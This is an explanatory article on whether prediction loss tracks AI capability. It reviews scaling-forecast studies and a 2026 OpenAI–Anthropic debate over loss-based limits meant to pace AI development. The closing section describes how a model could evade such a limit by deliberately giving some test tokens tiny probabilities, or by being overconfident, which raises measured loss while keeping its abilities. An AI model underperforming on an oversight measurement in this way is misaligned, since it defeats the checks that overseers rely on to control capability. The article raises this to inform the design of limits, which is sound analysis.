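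Suppose a model matches human writing exactly, except that one token in 100 is gibberish that no person would produce. Its excess loss on human text is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so by the formula it should go undetected for about 300 tokens. But a judge who reads the model's own output will reach the first gibberish token after about 100 tokens and be certain that a model wrote it. Loss measures the probability the model assigns to human text, so it is a weaker guide than one might expect to the text the model generates. Loss is weaker still as a guide when errors build up because the model continues from its own mistakes.

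### Imitation and work

The method assumes that a model nobody can tell from a competent person is itself competent. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that the reverse does not hold, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no human would use. Because a model could do the work without imitating people, they present their estimate as an upper bound on the computing power required. Developers may find a method that needs less. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate because it rewards results whether or not they resemble what a person would have written.

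The more damaging question is whether imitation is sufficient. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's own summary, argues that it is, because any defect in the model's competence would give a judge something to detect. That is true only of defects that show in the text. Suppose half of all trials of a certain type of drug succeed. A perfect imitator of trial reports will describe a success half the time, with plausible tables and suitable caveats, whether or not the drug works. A judge who sees only the reports can do no better than chance at telling the imitations from real ones, since both have the same distribution. But only the real reports contain discoveries. Barnett's summary sets this problem aside by supposing that a paper of genuinely high quality must come from a process that did the research, which assumes that the judge has access to more than the paper.

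A model's average loss could also keep falling because it gets better at text unrelated to science, while its scientific ability does not improve, as a commenter on the summary pointed out. A separate scaling law for scientific writing would address this, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the one it used came from general internet text.

Barnett thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but still considered it better than the alternatives. Sempere described its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. Even the bound holds only if imitation is sufficient, and the drug trials show that sometimes it is not. That assumption is safest for work whose entire value lies in the text, such as a short story or a routine letter, and weakest for work like research, the task Epoch AI chose as its anchor.

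## From prediction loss to scores on tasks

To estimate what a given loss means for ability, developers usually train a series of small models, record the loss and benchmark scores of each, and extend the pattern to a larger model they have not yet trained. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers have done this with small models that used only about 1% of the larger model's computing power. The method can work whether or not prediction amounts to understanding, as long as loss and scores move together in a regular way and continue to do so beyond the models already measured.

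### The two-step forecast

Early attempts to predict accuracy directly from compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, often gave noisy results. The usual method now goes through the loss, an approach that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) credits to Akshita Bhagia and colleagues in 2024. The first step predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, meaning the model's surprise at the right answer once it has read the question:

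$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is compute, and researchers fit the other three numbers to the small models. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, while $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how far above that floor a model is and how quickly it approaches it. The second step turns the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

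$\gamma$ is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 on a four-option test. $L_0$ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. Some papers use the loss on general text instead of the loss on correct answers, as *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) did to compare training datasets.

If model size and the amount of training text vary separately, the first formula has a term for each:

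$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and $D$ is the number of training tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits this formula to the loss of small models on general text, with $E = 1.35$, $A = 205$, $B = 16{,}597$, $\alpha = 0.283$ and $\beta = 0.435$. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, these values give a loss of about 2.71 nats. Doubling the training tokens lowers it to about 2.53.

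The two-step forecast can be accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applied it to CORE, which averages accuracy over 22 tasks, adjusted so that guessing earns zero. The researchers fitted curves for 17 of the tasks and scaled their average up to the full score. For a model left out of every fit, they predicted 0.3837 and measured 0.3865, with a margin of 0.0015. But the forecast was of an average, in which errors on individual tasks can cancel out.

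Either step can go wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the loss formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it against larger ones. The result depended on how thoroughly they had tuned hyperparameters, the training settings a developer chooses in advance. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 the law was clearly visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Even then, separate samples of runs gave very different values for the floor $E$, which dominates any forecast far beyond the data.

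The second step is weakest on the flat part of the S-curve. On a four-option test with $L_0 = 1$ and $k = 6$, accuracy rises from 25.2% to 28.6% as the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, a change too small to detect reliably with 200 questions. As the loss falls from 1.5 to 1.0, accuracy rises to 62.5%. If all the small models are on the flat part, many combinations of $k$ and $L_0$ fit their scores equally well but give very different forecasts for the large model. *Item Response Scaling Laws* notes that the fit is sensitive even to the fitting software's starting values.

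A correct forecast of average accuracy may also mislead anyone who plans to let the model try several times. Suppose a model always solves half the questions and never solves the others. Its average accuracy is 50%, and it still solves only 50% of the questions when given ten attempts at each. Treating every attempt as a coin toss, with the same 50% chance on every question, would predict 99.9%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) proves that applying the average to every question never underestimates the success rate, and overestimates it whenever questions differ in difficulty.

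### How a smooth change becomes a jump

The S-curve is an empirical fit, but simple arithmetic explains part of its shape. If only one string of $n$ tokens counts as correct, the probability that the model writes it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{whole answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i = e^{-nL}$$

where $L$ is the average loss on the tokens of the answer. The table assumes an answer of 50 tokens and the same probability of success on each.

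| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 95% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the loss falls by less than a tenth of a nat and the success rate rises more than a hundredfold. The success rate jumps because the scoring rule gives no credit for 49 correct tokens out of 50, not because the model's predictions change suddenly. Real tasks are often scored less strictly, since several answers may count as correct, and a model that writes out its reasoning can detect a mistake. Applying the same arithmetic to actions rather than tokens requires further assumptions.

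### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models scored close to chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. They called these abilities emergent. The observation worried people who hoped to anticipate risks, since they would not be able to predict from small models what a larger one could do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the analysis could produce such jumps. They blamed all-or-nothing scoring, as in the table above, and tests with too few questions. On a 200-question test with 50-token answers, a model with a per-token success rate of 0.90 would get about one answer right. At 0.85 it would almost certainly get none, the same score as a model that had learned nothing. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case of hidden progress. Its models built on Mamba, an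 alternative to the standard transformer design, never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions. Yet their loss on the correct answers followed the same type of smooth curve as on other tests.

A better scoring rule does not remove every jump in task scores. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that these scores become predictable only after the loss falls below a threshold. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites other work in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Lourie and colleagues still treat the problem as reduced but not solved in their 2026 paper.

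The dispute therefore only partly resolves the original worry. A jump in accuracy is poor evidence that something abrupt happened inside a model, and a finer measure will often show steady progress beforehand. But that progress does not necessarily show when accuracy will start to rise. The jump also matters in practice if only a complete answer is useful. Someone who needs all 50 tokens to be right will find the model in the first row of the table almost useless and the one in the fourth row quite useful, even though the two models' losses are close.

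### What the wrong options add

Multiple-choice tests have a further complication. For base models, the scorer usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options and counts the largest as its choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this calculation for five model families on twelve benchmarks. It starts from the probability of the correct option among everything the model could have written, and divides it by the total for the listed options:

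$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The model earns a point if this share is larger than that of any other option.

Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends partly on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it gives each of the three wrong options 0.2, but wrong if it gives 0.6 to one of them. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 nats in both cases, so no formula can use that loss alone to predict whether the model gets the question right.

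For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely several measures of performance correlated with compute within a model family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the probability of the correct answer. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options lowered the share to 40%, and converting the result into right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the relationship because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

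The problem does not simply average out over more questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them overtakes the right answer or falls behind it, so there is no reason for the changes to cancel across questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which might make the wrong options predictable too. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

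Forecasts like the one for CORE can still be accurate on this account. The S-curve has no term for the wrong options, but when researchers fit it to a series of models, the fitted curve reflects the typical effect of those options in that series. The forecast holds if the next model spreads its probability over wrong answers in much the same way. A change in training data or in the set of answer choices could alter that pattern without changing the loss on the right answer.

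### Runs that fall on one curve

Several controlled studies support the idea that models with equal loss get equal scores on tasks. This may hold even where nobody can forecast the scores, because all the models may lie on a single curve of score against loss, with a bend that wasn't visible in the smaller models' results.

Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on text from one large corpus, Dolma-3. They trained some models once on fresh text, and others many times on the same text or on that text together with paraphrases written by another model. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, against loss on held-out text, the results followed the same curve for all model sizes and training strategies. They concluded that the loss was enough to predict these models' abilities, however the models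 had been trained.

The curve is good evidence for models of this kind, but it covers less than that conclusion suggests. All the text came from one corpus or was paraphrased from it. The models were also too small to solve many problems from GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, or HumanEval, a programming test. For such tests, Qin and colleagues measured the models' loss on the correct answers instead of their accuracy. Those results show that one loss predicts another, but they don't cover the step from loss to accuracy, where the wrong options and the all-or-nothing scoring make scores hard to predict.

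Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied more factors. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and related loss on general text to loss on the correct answers of benchmarks. They measured loss per byte so that they could fairly compare models that split text into different tokens. They then changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Switching from a transformer to Mamba had little effect, as did changing the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the model size or the optimizer settings. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from a corpus shifted it slightly.

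Lourie and colleagues (2026) build on this result. They assume that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. To check this, they compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where a normalising step occurs, and both followed a common trend on easy tests. In small controlled runs, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss also predicted scores after reinforcement learning. A researcher who is improving a model's design on fixed data can therefore use loss as a guide without forecasting any particular score. Lourie and colleagues add that the correspondence between loss and ability no longer holds when the data changes.

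### Single tasks and different data

Performance is less regular on individual tasks. Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that, as loss fell, performance followed a simple curve on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to identify a trend, or improved suddenly.

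The 39% comes from one set of models and one simple curve, a straight line after a transformation of the loss, so it is not a general rate of failure. Lourie and colleagues classed sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but the two-step method could fit some of those cases if the small models reached the steep part. Tasks on which performance falls or fluctuates are a greater problem, since neither curve allows for them.

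The paper also shows that the relationship between loss and task scores depends on the text used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on the web corpus C4 and others on another web corpus, RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but lower when it was measured on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

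Small differences in the test can also matter. On CommonsenseQA, one group found that scores rose and then fell as loss decreased, while another found a clean curve. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, which the wrong-options account suggests could matter, though other details also differed. One study found no trend on BoolQ because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

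Some of the scatter is noise from training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that task scores kept rising and falling from one checkpoint to the next. In the last fifth of the largest model's training, its multiple-choice score averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.029, while the average over all task categories varied by only 0.006. Larger models did not reliably have steadier scores. A three-point gap between two models on one task may therefore depend on which checkpoints are compared, and averaging over many tasks makes a loss curve look more predictive than it is for any single task.

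Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, looked for the missing information in the loss itself. They first trained two series of models on the same sources of text mixed in different proportions. With the same compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Publicly available models with the same average loss also differed in their scores. Because the plain average can hide the few tokens that bear on a given task, as in the earlier physics example, Ge and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum:

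$$S = -\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i w_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $N_c$ is the number of characters in the text and $w_i$ is the weight of token $i$. They chose the weights that best predicted benchmark scores for smaller models in each family, then tested them on larger ones. Across more than 50 models, the weighted loss predicted scores on six benchmarks much better than the plain average did. The squared errors were around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical miss of about three percentage points.

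This is evidence that a model's token-by-token predictions contain information about its abilities that averaging discards, but it does not show that anyone could have picked the important tokens in advance. Ge and colleagues learned the weights from the scores of already-tested models, using text drawn largely from the same benchmarks, so an unfamiliar task would need new weights and new test results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly criticises the S-curve for assuming that one average is enough to predict every task. It uses the individual token losses and a model's earlier scores instead.

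### Lower loss and worse results after further training

The models discussed so far have all been base models. Post-training can change how loss relates to task scores, because a base model with a lower loss may be harder to improve. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* by varying weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of particular tasks.

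In one group, every model had a billion parameters and trained on the same data for the same length of time. The standard weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.6088. Values of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, yet those two models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems. Choosing among the three by loss would therefore have meant picking the worst starting point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found single curves and also saw little effect from optimizer settings, but they measured the models before any fine-tuning. The findings are compatible because models that predict equally well can still differ in how readily they learn something new.

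Han and colleagues still found that lower loss generally went with better results, although each group had at most ten models, so the correlations are only suggestive. Their models had no more than 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that for very large models with long training, the benefit of a much lower loss may outweigh the benefit of easier learning.

A chemistry study suggests that how a developer lowers the loss also matters. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in missing symbols in written descriptions of molecules, then tested them on 36 tasks such as predicting a molecule's properties. When they made the model larger, loss and task results mostly improved together. When they trained a small model for longer, its loss kept falling through four passes over the data, but its task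 results peaked before the end of the first. During the longer training, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks in a test that left the model unchanged and trained only a simple readout on top of it. Because molecules are not ordinary text and filling gaps is not next-token prediction, the study shows only that task results can worsen as loss falls, and doesn't establish that this is common in language models.

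### Confidence and accuracy

Loss can also rank two models wrongly on the very answers it measures, because it rewards well-judged confidence as well as correctness. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, $1-\gamma$ (here $\gamma$ is the probability left for the other answer). If it is right a fraction $a$ of the time, its loss is

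$$L = -a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has a loss of 0.47 nats. One that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has a loss of 0.42 nats. The less accurate model has the lower loss, and therefore the lower perplexity, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the other model's loss. Ranking the models this way may be right for someone who will act on the stated probabilities, but it is wrong for someone who only needs the answer.

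Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can make an error even when its loss is low. Their theorem covers copying strings of ones and zeros with a broad class of transformers that always output the most probable token. If a model confidently copies some string correctly at every length, then for long enough strings, there is another string that differs by one digit and that the model copies wrongly with almost the same loss. Changing one digit among thousands barely affects the model's output, so the model writes the original string again. Suppose it gives the changed digit a probability of one in a million. The loss on that token is 13.8 nats, but this adds only 0.0014 nats to the average loss over a string of 10,000 tokens.

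How often loss misranks models in practice depends on the inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model on strings of up to 16 digits to tell whether the number of ones was odd or even, and saved it every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between loss and accuracy across these checkpoints was −0.94, so lower loss almost always meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. The task is artificial and the model is tiny, but the result shows that loss can rank models correctly on familiar inputs and still misrank the same models on unfamiliar ones.

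### What each study held fixed

Most of the apparent disagreement disappears once one compares what the researchers kept the same.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Outcome | Did loss settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Source corpus, model design | Size, repetition, paraphrasing | Average accuracy on five tests | Yes |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Other factors, as far as possible | Data, design, size, settings | Loss on correct answers | Yes, unless the data changed |
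| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Training corpus and text used to measure loss | Size, length of training | Performance on single tasks | Simple curve on 18 of 46 |
| Ge and colleagues | Compute, or average loss | Data mix, model family | Accuracy on single tests | No, but weighted loss did better |
| Han and colleagues | Data, design, size | Weight decay | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Not always |
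| Veličković and colleagues | One small training run | Stage of training | Accuracy on longer inputs | No |

Training data has the largest effect on how loss relates to task scores. Models of different sizes and designs tend to reach the same scores at the same loss if they were trained on the same text, but often do not if the text differed. The scoring rule has the next largest effect. Loss on the correct answers and averages over several tests behave far more regularly than accuracy on a single task. The training recipe has little effect on scores measured right after pretraining, but it can affect how much a model gains from fine-tuning.

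The two-step method is therefore well suited to a developer who enlarges a model without changing its data or recipe, and who forecasts the average score on tests where the small models already beat chance. Comparing two companies' base models by loss is much less informative, because their data and recipes differ and their losses may be measured on different text or with different tokens.

These experiments test scale less than any other condition. Qin and colleagues stopped at 600 million parameters and Han and colleagues at 4 billion, because such comparisons require many complete training runs. Applying their results to the largest current models assumes that the relationship between loss and scores stays the same over a much greater range of model sizes than any of them covered.

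## Prediction loss as a limit on how capable AI may become

The controlled experiments on loss used models with at most a few billion parameters, but in November and December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their strongest models in a debate over how to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. Both companies want to avoid uncontrolled recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger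 AI systems.

### One number for a model's strength

Pachocki argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent. A program that uses a predictor to store text needs one bit for a token the predictor gave a probability of 1 in 2, and ten bits for a token it gave a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. If this process is the main source of a model's abilities, prediction loss is the natural quantity to track.

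OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. It reported the results as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. These losses are low because code is repetitive. On average, GPT-3.5's loss is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the unreleased model's is equivalent to choosing among 2.1.

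According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose loss because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates slowly, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly every question. His other reasons are that a falling loss may indicate abilities nobody has tested for yet, and that developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop before that stage, when some of the risks may arise.

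*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki also acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare across companies, and they do not correspond to test results that call for a particular action. Nobody knows how low they can go. They also leave out progress made after pretraining, which is the subject of Kaplan's strongest evidence.

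### Equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 reports.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
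| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length, and a base model's loss does not reflect that training. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points. According to Epoch AI, the best scores among models without such training rose by only 6 points a year, so they would have taken more than three and a half years to rise that much. Epoch AI's public scores for o1 and o3, 142.7 and 147.1, are close to those in Anthropic's version of the index, so the comparison does not depend on that version.

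Suppose developers had agreed not to train models below a loss of 0.89. That limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A stricter limit of 0.903 would have stopped both but still allowed o1, which also scores higher than GPT-4.5. No limit could have separated o1 from GPT-4o, because their losses are practically the same.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's own data. 机器之心 reports that their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

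Loss is informative about capability when the rest of the training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. This fits the small controlled runs in which pretraining loss predicted scores after reinforcement learning. From GPT-4o to o3, it was the rest of the training that changed, so these figures do not show that loss is irrelevant to capability.

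Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A low loss suggests that a developer can get at least a certain level of ability out of a model, while a high loss does not rule out a strong model. A lower bound is enough for an early warning, but a limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to keep every permitted model below some level of capability.

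### What reinforcement learning needs from a base model

A simple account of reinforcement learning explains how capability can rise so much while loss stays the same. The model attempts each training problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no success to reinforce, so the base model must already give good answers enough probability for some to appear among its attempts.

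*The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper on how pretraining enables post-training, calls this property coverage. For a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, it compares the probability of the answer in the source of good answers with its probability under the model, and measures how often the shortfall is at least a factor of $N$:

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left(\frac{p_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)} \ge N\right)$$

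If the model almost never gives an answer from the source less than a hundredth of the probability the source gives it, a few hundred attempts will usually produce an answer about as good as one drawn from the source. The excess loss on whole answers is the average logarithm of the ratio of the source's probability to the model's. This average can be low even if the ratio is enormous on a large minority of problems, and on those problems reinforcement learning may have no good answers to reinforce.

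An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose each problem has one acceptable answer, to which the model gives probability $q$. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Two base models prepare for reinforcement learning with 200 attempts at each problem.

| | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 1% on every problem | 90% on half the problems, 0.02% on the rest |
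| Average loss on the correct answer | 4.61 nats | 4.31 nats |
| Success rate on a single attempt | 1% | 45% |
| Problems solved at least once in 200 attempts | 87% | 52% |

Model B has the lower loss and a far better score before reinforcement learning. But on nearly half the problems it never succeeds, so training has nothing to reinforce, while model A succeeds at least once on most problems. Real training is less clear-cut, because a skill learned on one problem can help with others, and A would improve slowly at first with only about two successes in 200 attempts. The example still shows that a company could rank two base models correctly by loss, and even by initial score, but be wrong about which would gain more from further training.

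Average loss is even less informative when answers are long. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a solution of 1,000 tokens. If every solution has that excess, each is about 22,000 times less likely under the model than it should be, and a few hundred attempts will rarely find one. But the average loss would be the same if a tenth of the solutions accounted for all of the excess and the other nine tenths were as likely as they should be.

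The paper also has a result more favourable to loss. Training on next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, and coverage can improve sooner than loss because it does not depend on answer length in the same way. This helps explain why a base model with lower loss is usually a better starting point for fine-tuning, although in the weight-decay experiment the model with the lowest loss gained the least.

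On this account, the base model behind o3 already gave good multi-step solutions enough probability for reinforcement learning to make them common. The near-equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 fit this explanation, but confirming it would require measuring how often the base model solved multi-step problems before that training.

### A bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI's figures also show the opposite mismatch, in which loss changes pace and capability scores do not. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They excluded OpenAI's unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range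 is roughly 4 to 10, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

If each step down in loss brought a fixed gain in capability, the capability indices should have bent upwards at about the same time. According to Techkoll, METR found no such break in Epoch AI's index or in its own. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's index scores began rising roughly twice as fast when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Yet the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 barely differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from the curve that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

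On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a tentative explanation. They suggested that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures single predictions, and, according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that letting a model reason in writing does not lower loss. Both capability indices include tests on which a model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Better use of long reasoning could have raised OpenAI's scores in 2024 and 2025, and better prediction could have contributed more in 2026, which would have kept the index on a fairly steady trend throughout.

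METR published this as a research note, which goes through less review than its reports. The explanation also requires gains from longer outputs to have slowed just as prediction began to improve faster, since otherwise the index would have begun rising faster. In support of the explanation, 机器之心 reports OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. A more direct test would give all the models the same problems, require an immediate answer, and check whether the scores' rate of improvement changes in early 2026.

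The cause of the faster fall in loss is also uncertain. AI systems may have begun to speed up research on pretraining. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that a more ordinary explanation should be the default: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep line mainly reflects a backlog and should flatten once OpenAI has worked through it.

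Anthropic's curve gives this some support. According to Techkoll, METR considers Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year in the first period and about 0.04 a year in the second, so on this rough calculation the pace doubled, far short of a sevenfold increase. The two companies use different data and units, so Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models predict text better.

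### Whether the bend is real

The bend could also be partly a measurement artefact, a concern Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

Recent models may train more heavily on code, in which case a test on code would exaggerate their broader progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested this on 19 reasoning models whose base models anyone can download, measuring the base models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous documents that all dated from after their training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and switching between them barely changed the main results. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI's own code could still be unusual in some way.

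OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens. If the same text has 5% fewer tokens and a model predicts it no better than before, its loss per token rises from 0.910 to 0.958. An uncorrected change could therefore hide some of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, making the early line too flat and exaggerating the later acceleration.

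### Which abilities appear at which loss

Even an accurate loss curve does not show what a model at a given loss will be able to do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki associates groundbreaking results in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76, but OpenAI made that association after it had the results. Liu and the Direct Approach both tried to estimate in advance what excess loss would let a model write a convincing scientific paper. Their thresholds varied widely with the assumed skill of the human judge, and neither identified the loss on this chart at which a model could prove new theorems.

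According to overfeed.news, Pachocki has now said that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. When a model might reach that range depends heavily on whether the acceleration lasts. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would get there in about two and a half to four months at METR's recent rate, or about one and a half to two and a half years at the rate before 2026. The forecast will be hard to assess either way, because "transformative capabilities" could describe many different results. A stronger test would specify particular tasks in advance and the loss at which models should first complete them.

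Yudkowsky's point also affects the choice of a limit. To defend a limit of 0.70, someone would need a reason to think that models at 0.72 are acceptable and models at 0.69 are not. Larsen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering a simpler rule, that companies not train any model with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. They think developers already have enough reason to slow down, including weak security and inadequate methods for controlling AI. Their argument therefore doesn't require knowing which abilities correspond to which losses, but it does assume that the present level is the right place to stop.

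### How a limit could change behaviour

Once loss is used to limit how capable AI may become, companies have a reason to keep the measured loss high while still improving their models. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

A less noticeable version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a model gives one in 500 test tokens a probability of only one in a million, although it could have predicted them almost perfectly. Each of those tokens adds 13.8 nats, which raises the average loss by about 0.028. That is nearly the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model, which predicts better. Overconfidence would have a similar effect, since the analysis by Veličković and colleagues implies that it can raise a model's loss without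 changing any of its answers.

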